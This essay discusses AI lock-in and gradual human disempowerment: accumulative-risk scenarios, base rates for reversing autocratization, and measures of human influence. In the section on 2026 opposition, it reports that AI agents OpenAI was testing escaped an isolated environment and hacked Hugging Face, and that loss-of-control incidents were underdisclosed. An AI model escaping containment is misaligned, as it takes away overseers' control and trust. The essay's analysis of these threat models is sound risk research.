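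Rossi reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to autonomy or any other moral value. People have reason to distrust a belief in their rulers' legitimacy if the rulers' own power produced it, just as a journal editor should not rely on a referee report written by the paper's author, even if the author knows the work best. Rossi treats this distortion as a matter of degree, because every society teaches its children to accept some of its arrangements. It is likely to be worse where power is more unequal, and a ruler who designs his subjects is an extreme case.

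Rossi argues that discrediting the belief gives people a reason to withdraw their support but does not show that the regime is bad. He would let those subject to power decide whether it is justified once they have cleared away the worst distortions. But if the ruler chose all their values, they may have no undistorted opinion to recover. The argument from adaptive preferences therefore removes the regime's best defence against the charge of harmful lock-in, but critics still need another standard to show harm. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, mentions the capability theorists Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who would ask what the citizens are actually able to do and be.

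If John Rawls was right, we could settle the matter without knowing where the preferences came from. Van der Vossen explains in *Consent to Unjust Institutions* that Rawls thought people could not bind themselves to obey autocratic and arbitrary governments, even if they tried. The ruler would be illegitimate however his subjects came to support him, and his permanent rule would count as harmful lock-in. But this answer would not apply to a designed population that supported a reasonably just government.

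The contrast between Greene's two populations seems the most useful way to judge such a case, because it focuses on whether the ruler would lose support if he governed badly. Citizens who could still turn against him would have a way to end his rule, even if he had designed every one of them. But a ruler who wanted to stay in power permanently would have strong reason to design citizens who couldn't turn against him.

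## Whether a gradual path needs a triggering event

Writers disagree about whether an irreversible loss can happen gradually or needs some event to complete it. For example, a ruler who made each generation slightly more loyal than the last might eventually be impossible to remove, though no single birth or decree had caused this.

### Where the writers disagree

Ord holds that an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is a single event. He calls it "the decisive moment of human history" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when taken together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this as an example of the conventional view that catastrophe arrives suddenly.

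But a decisive moment can cause little immediate harm. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects passages from *The Precipice* in which Ord allows for slower losses. He dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst damage comes much later. He also compares locking in the present state of civilisation to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's prospects.

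Three other accounts give a single moment less importance:

- Kasirzadeh thinks a society can weaken slowly, but in her account a triggering event still sets off the final collapse.
- Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated attempt to seize power.
- *AGI and Lock-in* allows that values might become locked in gradually, with no sharp point at which it happens.

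Kasirzadeh is closer to Ord than her criticism suggests. If a society could recover before the trigger but not after it, the trigger is a decisive moment, even though it is only one of many causes. The deeper disagreement is about whether such a moment is necessary.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis concerns "abrupt large-scale events" that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose single-minded pursuit of making paperclips destroys humanity. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

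She supports the second hypothesis with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and may grow, as when one power station fails and overloads the rest. A superintelligence would disrupt everything from a single source. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt part of the economy, politics or the military. As these disruptions overlap, society becomes less able to correct any of them.

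Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. By then, five kinds of problem have built up:

- Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals hijack household devices to attack infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
- Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and trust has eroded.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.
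- People censor themselves because AI systems are always watching, and some suffer discriminatory profiling.

None of this has yet destroyed civilisation. The collapse then unfolds as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people, and financial markets that AI had already destabilised collapse.
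3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have divided people, which makes order harder to restore.
4. AI systems whose errors had been minor begin to fail seriously, including in healthcare and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. So many systems have failed together that civilisation may never recover.

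The scenario explains how damage could spread better than it explains why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could be enough to bring down a fragile society, but the scenario's trigger is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The earlier weakening is to blame only if a healthier society would have recovered from the same attack. That is plausible, since its people would trust one another more and its markets would be steadier, but she does not work through the comparison.

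Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis can become global. But the pandemic's rapid spread is not evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes the hypothesis more realistic, and she proposes simulations to test it. She does not specify where the critical thresholds lie.

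A triggering event may affect when a society collapses more than whether it does. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a shock large enough to break a healthy society, and a 10% chance of one large enough to break a weakened society. Over 30 years, the healthy society has a 3% chance of collapsing and the weakened one has a 96% chance, though nobody can predict which shock would cause the collapse or when. This assumes that the weakened society stays weak for all 30 years. If it recovered after five, it would have a 59% chance of avoiding such a shock in that time.

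The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They suggested that a serious accident might frighten people into banning dangerous AI. Vredenburgh finds this less convincing when risk accumulates. Her example is banks, which held less and less cash over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the system could no longer absorb a shock. A society losing its resilience to AI might likewise have no accident alarming enough to prompt action until it was already fragile.

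*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the hypothesis to employment and argues that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could together have catastrophic effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. It suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Such a break might speed up a gradual loss or stop it.

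### Three kinds of gradual path

Kasirzadeh compares her hypothesis to a frog in slowly heating water, and a critical threshold to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. Neither image includes a separate trigger, since the heat or pressure that did the earlier damage also does the last of it. It helps to distinguish three kinds of path:

- **Weakening plus a trigger.** Slow damage leaves a society fragile, and a separate event then breaks it. Without that event, the society might have recovered.
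- **An unnoticed threshold.** The same slow pressure continues until the system can no longer return to its earlier state. The last small increase has a much larger effect than the ones before it. The change has a date, even if nobody knows it.
- **Steady narrowing.** The range of likely futures shrinks a little at a time, and no step has a much larger effect than the steps around it. Any exact date for lock-in is a convention.

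One can classify a case by asking what would have happened without the final step. If the society would have been weak but recoverable without an outside shock, the shock was a trigger. If the society could have recovered under slightly less of the same pressure, there was a threshold. If leaving out any one step would have made only a small difference, the path narrowed steadily.

| Example | Kind of path | Reason |
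|---|---|---|
| The perfect storm | Weakening plus a trigger | The cyberattack turns a fragile society into a collapsing one. |
| Bank reserves | A threshold, then a trigger | Low reserves remove the banks' protection, and a shock then causes the crisis. |
| Arthur's insurers | An unnoticed threshold | An ordinary sale puts one system three buyers ahead and settles the market. |
| The earlier model of lost skill | An unnoticed threshold | A small increase in pressure makes skill drop suddenly. |
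| Pierson's urn | Steady narrowing | The mix of colours settles without a decisive draw. |
| Lock-in escape velocity | Steady narrowing, in the smooth version | The chance of permanent rule rises a little with each year the leaders survive. |
| Gradual disempowerment | Steady narrowing or a threshold | It depends on how strongly a loss of influence in one system causes losses in others. |

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models the threshold case. In its model, reliance on a tool leads to more reliance, and a person can settle into either of two stable states. Someone who is unsure of their goals may let a powerful tool set those goals. To take that role back, they would have to understand the tool's whole model of goals and methods, which may be too large for any person to learn. The paper rates its evidence for the two stable states as moderate and indirect, so the model shows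 how a threshold could arise but does not establish that people face one.

Other writers mix these paths together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a weakening that lasts until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Its example, however, comes from gradual disempowerment: AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. That example does not require a critical event. A country that prepared for gradual disempowerment only by protecting itself against shocks could still lose control, even if it avoided every shock.

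### Ten small steps

Steady narrowing may seem too weak to produce lock-in, because every step is so small. The earlier example of three possible regimes shows why this is a mistake. The table divides its fall in uncertainty, from 1.56 to 0.54 bits, into ten equal steps:

| Year | Uncertainty left (bits) | Total fall (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.20 |
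| 3 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

If a fall in uncertainty of half a bit counts as significant, no single year qualifies, but the first five years together do. If lock-in instead requires less than 0.6 bits of remaining uncertainty, it happens in the tenth year. Uncertainty falls by the same amount every year, so the fifth and tenth years stand out only because of where each definition sets its cut-off. The threshold in the model of lost skill, by contrast, is part of the system and would exist under any definition.

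The result does not depend on the steps being equal in bits. Suppose instead that the likeliest regime gains five percentage points a year, rising from 40% to 90%, while the other two decline in proportion. Uncertainty then falls by about 0.03 bits in the first year and about 0.2 in the last, and the fall is well short of half a bit in every year.

Definitions of catastrophe that require a single event can miss a gradual loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If a totalitarian regime takes over and the last hope of escape disappears later, they count two catastrophes. That works for two large losses, but if ten events each destroy 20% of the remaining expected value, together they destroy 89% of the original value, even though no single event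 destroys half.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that avoids the need to call the whole series an event. Under this definition, a catastrophe occurred between two times if a large enough fraction of expected value was lost between them. Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable cut-off. In this example, the total loss passes 50% at the fourth step and would pass 90% only at an eleventh. Greaves considers the vagueness of the cut-off desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is also vague.

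The ancient sorites paradox has the same structure. Removing one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap. If it always did, someone could remove grains until only one was left, and that grain would still be a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails, but few conclude that one grain is a heap. It is similarly a mistake to argue that because no single year locks in a society, no series of years can. The boundary is vague, so it is unclear whether the society is locked in during some of the middle years, but the first and last years still differ. In the example, one regime's chance of prevailing rises from 40% to 90%, whether or not the result is called lock-in.

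Unlike someone taking sand from a heap, who can put it back, a society that waits until it is clearly locked in may no longer be able to reverse the earlier steps.

Vredenburgh describes a practical version of the problem, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve 1,000 AI systems, each of which adds an independent 0.05% chance of catastrophe. Each system may look safe enough to approve on its own, but together they carry a 39% chance of catastrophe. The principle leaves open whether to assess each system or the whole series, so two regulators could both follow it and reach opposite decisions.

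### Causes, moments and noticing

Calling a loss gradual can mean that no single cause stands out, that no single moment stands out, or that nobody notices the loss at the time. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could lose control through many local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them rational, with no single cause standing out. A hospital delegates scheduling, a bank delegates lending and a ministry delegates appeals, and nobody intends the overall result. But a loss of control with many causes can still have an obvious triggering moment. In the perfect storm scenario, historians might argue for decades about what had weakened society, but everyone would know when it collapsed.

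A process can also have one clear cause without happening at a clear moment. For example, historians could identify the plan behind the president's slow power grab described earlier but disagree about the day it succeeded.

People can fail to notice a change even when it has a clear cause and an exact date. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it, but only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has already made the regime permanent. If everyone else found out ten years later, the discovery would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have happened ten years earlier. People can also know about a loss without being able to name a decisive moment, as they might if a statistics office reported every quarter that workers' share of national income had fallen.

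Convergence Analysis quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a future in which there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. His claim is about whether people recognize such a moment, so there might still have been a decisive one that they missed or could not agree on.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that people might miss such a loss because one catastrophic event is easier to imagine and describe than harm that builds up through everyday use of AI. This could explain an absence of warnings, but it is not evidence of a danger. The paper also uses "accumulative" for risks that develop through repeated conversations with AI, without requiring the triggering event in Kasirzadeh's account.

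Kulveit and colleagues expect that economic growth might mask people's loss of influence. But even people who noticed the loss could find it hard to resist, because of the corporate lobbying and persuasion described earlier. Evidence that the public had noticed would therefore count against only part of their case. The rest depends on whether people could still act together.

### A point of no return before the technology exists

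In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that the point of no return might come well before the technology that makes lasting control possible. Nobody can yet build an AI system that would enforce a constitution for a million years, but he thinks lock-in escape velocity is probably already achievable. A government could become permanent in practice if nobody was likely to remove it before the technology arrived.

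How plausible this is depends heavily on how soon the technology arrives. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of losing power each year until then, and would certainly use the technology to stay in power forever. If the technology is ten years away, the government has an 82% chance of permanent rule. If it is 100 years away, the chance is 13%, and if it is 240 years away, less than 1%. MacAskill expects AGI within years or decades, so his suggestion makes most sense for governments in power shortly before AGI arrives.

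It is much less convincing for his example of the American Founding Fathers, which he offers only as a possibility. Someone in 1787 who knew that the technology was more than two centuries away would have had little reason to think the outcome settled. If the founders' values do last, the Constitution will have been an important early cause, but it was not a point of no return if many later events could still have changed the result.

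A point of no return that comes before the technology is therefore only as reliable as the forecast of when the technology will arrive. If the government with an 82% chance of permanent rule learned that the technology would take 100 years instead of ten, its chance would drop to 13%.

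## What pushes back, and how often losses have been reversed

If a government has a 2% chance of losing power each year, it is because people vote, strike, sue, defect and plot against it. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts of gradual loss leave out most of this opposition. For example, voters angered by layoffs might elect a government that slows automation.

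### Why people might not go quietly

Jedlička accuses both accounts of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the metaphor, from Roland's book *War and Technology*, that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. His paper describes several social mechanisms that could affect that decision.

People act on what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. When a company lays off staff, the real cause may matter less than who the public blames. Higher interest rates may explain part of the shortfall in American office jobs described earlier, but graduates who blame AI could still organise against it.

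Grievances can also turn into movements. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers. But he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to defend the technology, so a country could divide into "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

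His list also includes path dependence, although it can help entrench a loss as well as prevent one. Early choices about training data, safety rules or whether to release a model openly may leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. A movement that won concessions while companies were making those choices could influence AI for decades, but one that arrived ten years later might find the choices very hard to undo, as with the late subsidies in Arthur's model.

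Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, the Chinese Communist Party controls the technology tightly, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". This is one of his better points, since a country that had kept its human officials and teachers could help others recover. However, a ruling party can control AI without giving the public any say over it, and Jedlička does not show that cautious countries could keep up with less cautious rivals.

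The remaining mechanisms are psychological. People may grow attached to AI companions and carers. In one experiment Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds with robots within days, even though the robots could not speak. But people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance. Some people might therefore defend AI carers while others resist them.

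Together these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a social singularity, a sudden break caused by the expectation of advanced AI. It could happen years before the technology exists, or prevent the technology from ever being built. To qualify, the response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, and protests and regulatory delays are not enough.

A social singularity might not protect people from lock-in. Jedlička writes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or settle a society's path permanently. A failed uprising could even be the triggering event missing from accounts of gradual lock-in. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape one set by something smarter than they are.

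His paper makes a good case that people will resist, but a weaker one that they will succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing revolts were often short-lived, and says that his framework is not a complete predictive model. To judge how often resistance works, we need a record that includes failed attempts.

### How often countries have turned back

Researchers have such a record for autocratization, in which a country becomes substantially less democratic. The main source is V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that draws on thousands of country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1.

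In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used this index to count declines and recoveries from 1900 to 2022. An episode of autocratization begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. They call the decline and the recovery together a "democratic turnaround" if the score rises by at least 0.10 and the rise begins within five years of the end of the decline.

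| Period | Finished episodes | Turnarounds | Share turned around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to the mid-1990s | 158 | 66 | 42% |
| Mid-1990s to 2022 | 46 | 32 | 70% |
| Whole period | 204 | 98 | 48% |

In 93% of the turnarounds, the country got back to roughly its old score or rose well above it. Nord (2025) later presented similar figures, which run to 2023 and include 102 turnarounds in 198 episodes.

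The 70% figure is probably too high. It leaves out 40 episodes that were still under way in 2022, and a decline that nobody manages to stop can stay in that group for years. If none of them turned around, the share since the mid-1990s would drop to 37%. Some declines also end because the autocrat has won. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) gives the examples of Russia and Türkiye, which have both settled into stable autocracy.

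However, the five-year rule leaves out some real recoveries, so a country can miss the deadline without being locked in. Argentina's return to democracy after the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 does not count as a turnaround because the gap between decline and recovery was six years. Ghana began to democratise in 1992, over a decade after a coup.

The count also combines very different events. Only 44 of the 98 turnarounds began in democracies, and the rest in countries that were already autocratic. Many of the 1940s turnarounds happened in European countries that regained democracy when Allied armies drove out the Nazis. These cases are weak evidence about whether people could remove a world government, which would have no foreign enemies to help remove it.

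Nord and Staffan Lindberg's *U-turns*, a 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, looks more closely at declines that began in democracies. In about 80% of them, the country became an autocracy. But democracy often returned soon afterwards, and 46% of all the declines ended in a recovery of this kind. Most recent recoveries involved some combination of independent courts, fair elections, united opposition parties and mass protest. Legislatures could do very little once a decline had started.

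Speed seems to matter a great deal. Successful reversals came, on average, about six years after the decline began. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Nord and Lindberg conclude that reversal then becomes "close to impossible". But the passage of time may not be the main reason. Weak autocrats tend to fall early, so most of those who last ten years are probably strong and would have been hard to remove in their second year too.

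Hungary is now a test of that conclusion. Voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026 after 16 years in power (Axios, *Earthquake in Hungary*, 2026). PISM, a Polish research institute, put turnout at a record 79.5% (*TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, 2026). The winning party took 53% of the vote and more than two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. But Chatham House expects the institutions Orbán left behind to limit how much the new government can do and how quickly (*Hungary election*, 2026). The election shows that voters can remove an entrenched leader after more than ten years, but it is too early to say whether Hungary's democracy will return to its earlier level.

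### Recoveries that do not last

A country can also recover and then relapse. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. They counted a recovery as lasting if the country's score did not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. Before 1994, about 82% of recoveries lasted. Of the 21 since then, only those in Mali and Malawi did, and both countries were no longer democracies by the sixth year.

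The sample is small, and five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so nobody could yet tell whether they would last. Without those five, two of 16 lasted, which is still a failure rate of nearly 90%. Any recoveries that ended between 2018 and 2021 would also bias the result, because by 2022 they had had time to fail the test but not to pass it. The drop since 1994 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

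Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons for the relapses:

- **Old loyalists stay in office.** In Poland, judges whom the previous ruling party had installed obstructed the new government's reforms. Removing them lawfully is slow, but breaking the rules to remove them faster weakens the rule of law.
- **New leaders like their predecessors' powers.** Many opposition politicians want office more than they want reform, and a president who inherits excessive powers has little reason to give them up.
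- **Democracies get less help from abroad.** Western governments have cut their support for democracy, while Russia, China and others offer autocrats money and political backing.

Both papers can be right, because Nord and colleagues study whether countries recover and Bianchi and colleagues study whether the recoveries last. Zambia is an example. Nord and colleagues open with it as a success, because an opposition candidate unexpectedly won the 2021 election and restored lost freedoms. Bianchi and colleagues use it as a warning, because his government later became intolerant of critics. V-Dem now reports that Zambia is sliding back towards autocracy, although it still technically counts as a recovery. Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), which compares the two papers, also finds them more consistent than they seem.

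Frequent relapses into autocracy are bad for democracy, but they are not evidence of lock-in, because if a country keeps moving between democracy and autocracy, neither has become permanent. A gradual lock-in would look more like the spiral that Bianchi and colleagues fear, in which each authoritarian episode makes the next recovery less likely. They raise this as a risk but do not show that it is happening.

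Our World in Data points out that people reversed the global declines in democracy of the 1930s and of the 1960s and 1970s. The present decline is harder to judge. Kaufman (2025) cites research showing that the share of countries that are democracies is still close to its all-time high, but cautions that such counts miss many declines that stop short of collapse. According to V-Dem, 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 were becoming more so.

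### Opposition to AI companies in 2026

AI companies met plenty of opposition in 2026, but much of it was about dangerous or deceptive products rather than people losing influence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. City & State PA (2026) reported in August that a coalition of state attorneys general had written to OpenAI demanding an immediate response. Later that month, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. The company had good reason to make these changes after such an attack, even without the letter.

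California went further in November and sued OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and adults.

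The suit could have a large effect if California wins. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants binding orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. Eighty violations would bring only $400,000 in penalties, so the orders matter more unless the court counts far more violations than that. A few weeks after California filed it, the suit was evidence of serious opposition but not yet of a change of course.

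According to California's complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. California also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A regulator that depends on a company for information may struggle to learn how much control people have already lost.

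State laws have modestly changed what companies must do. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar rules that take effect in January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. These requirements make it easier to see what developers are doing, but they don't limit how much work or authority people hand over to AI.

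The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, has also been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies. Unlike a protest group, the FTC can compel answers, but its demand for documents does not require either company to change anything.

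Only Anthropic's decision to delay training clearly changed the timing of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay was voluntary, so Anthropic can end it without anyone else's approval.

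These measures are evidence against the view that the public is passive. Governments investigated, legislated and sued while people still did most of the work and held all the public offices. But none of the measures has redirected AI development, so none is a social singularity in Jedlička's sense.

### Whether the same levers would still work

Courts, elections and strikes reversed past losses because rulers still needed officials, soldiers and workers. If AI replaced all three groups, people could lose these means of reversal together, and the historical success rate would be of little use in predicting their chances.

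Hungary shows how much can depend on individuals. Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán, had belonged to the ruling party until he broke with it two years earlier and built up a rival party. A ruler who relied on loyal AI systems would have fewer insiders who might break away like this.

Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt. As he reads them, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would stop a revolution. So they expect resistance to come too late or be too weak. The historical record cannot directly refute that, because no past ruler had such forces.

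The best answer is that people can act before they lose these levers. Workers who expect automation may organise before it reaches them, and lawmakers may regulate systems before companies build them. The state laws of 2026 are a small example. If citizens kept automated systems out of the army and the courts, they would not have to defeat an automated state later.

The record offers less support for this answer than the 48% and 70% figures suggest, because most of the democracies that recovered did so only after breaking down. Since 1994, democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 declines whose outcome is known. People stopped the other eight, or 16%, before a breakdown. If people could not reverse a decline after a breakdown, 16% would be a better starting point than 70%.

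Even that comparison is rough. More than half of all democracies have had no decline since 1994, and in some of them this may be because people acted before an episode could be recorded. A breakdown also does not remove every means of resistance. Zambia was an autocracy when its voters removed the president in 2021.

The chance of reversing a loss depends heavily on how long opponents have to act. Suppose they have a 12% chance of succeeding in each year that their levers still work. Their overall chance would be 47% over five years and 72% over ten. If automation removed the levers after three years, it would be only 32%, even if they were just as determined and well organised. Slower adoption of AI would give them more time, but this would help only if they used it.

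### What history's base rate covers

About half of all declines in democracy have reversed fairly soon. This is a useful base rate for individual countries whose rulers still need large numbers of people, and in those countries a steep decline is poor evidence of a permanent one. Anyone who expects people to give up their influence without a struggle also has to explain why AI would differ from most earlier threats to that influence.

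The record cannot show that permanent losses never happen. It covers little more than a century, so a regime that will last another thousand years looks the same in the data as one that will fall next decade. It also leaves out some of the most entrenched regimes. Nord and colleagues note that closed autocracies such as North Korea cannot have a turnaround, because their democracy scores were never high enough to fall by much.

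There is also no base rate for the whole world losing its influence at once. Countries that recovered often had foreign allies, exiles in free countries or successful neighbours to imitate, and none of these would help if every country had lost its influence in the same way. The differences between countries that Jedlička describes matter most here, because even a few countries that had kept human control could still offer some outside help.

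A forecaster could reasonably start near even odds of recovery for a country whose rulers still depend on its workers, soldiers and voters, then lower the estimate as that dependence shrinks. No past case shows how far to lower it, because no government has ever been able to do without all three groups at once.

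## How to detect shrinking options and keep a way back

A forecaster who bases the odds of recovery on how much a government still depends on its people needs a way to measure that dependence. The usual measures of how well a country is doing are a poor guide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a largely automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services while its citizens lost their influence over it. Because these benefits would be real, they could hide the loss. Fewer protests would also be ambiguous, because people might be content or the police might be using AI to stop protests before they start.

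Elections could also look healthy. In Sahoo's scenario, they continue, but representatives ratify whatever the algorithms recommend. An observer who checked turnout and recounted the ballots would find nothing wrong.

Asking people whether they are satisfied may not help either. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, making their value judgments for them or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, the ones with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, so a company that watched only its ratings could see them improve as the problem grew.

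### Measuring influence directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political metrics. The best data are for labour's share of output, which the US government publishes every quarter for the nonfarm business sector. This series leaves out government and some other employers, so it can't be compared with the 60% of GDP mentioned earlier. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the share as 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports a further drop to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

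The argument about disempowerment predicts a large and lasting drop in labour's share, but most of this drop came too early for AI to have caused it. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

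Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the US economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two was capital's share of income, which rises as labour's falls and had been rising long before generative AI. The tracker also includes explosive growth, which could happen with or without a loss of human influence.

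The other metrics have thinner data:

| Metric | What it would capture | Data in 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | How much of the economy runs on AI | Estimates of AI use and of its value to consumers | AI may produce a great deal while people still direct it |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Who runs companies | No widely accepted measure | A manager who signs whatever the AI recommends looks like a human decision-maker |
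| Spending by AI without supervision | Money that moves without a person's approval | Mostly companies' private records | Someone may approve thousands of payments unread |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Where resources are going | Company valuations, though analysts must decide which industries are AI-heavy | People may own and control the AI companies |
| Popular content made mainly by people | Who produces culture | Partial counts, which rely on identifying AI work | A human writer may follow an AI's suggestions throughout |
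| Number and depth of relationships with AI | How much personal influence AI could have | Surveys and studies of conversations | Frequent chats need not mean dependence |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the law | The text of laws, which researchers can analyse | Laws were complex before AI, and AI may help people understand them |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | How far the state relies on AI | Scattered disclosures, with security uses often secret | A count of systems does not show how much weight officials give them |
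| Effect of democratic procedures on outcomes | Whether votes change anything | Expert ratings such as V-Dem's, and studies comparing policy with public opinion | Voters may get what they want because AI shaped what they want |

The available figures do not measure AI's share of GDP. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53% of the population uses generative AI and that US consumers get $172 billion a year in value from it. That value is what people gain beyond what they pay, so GDP does not include it. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of this kind, but how to interpret them remains unsettled.

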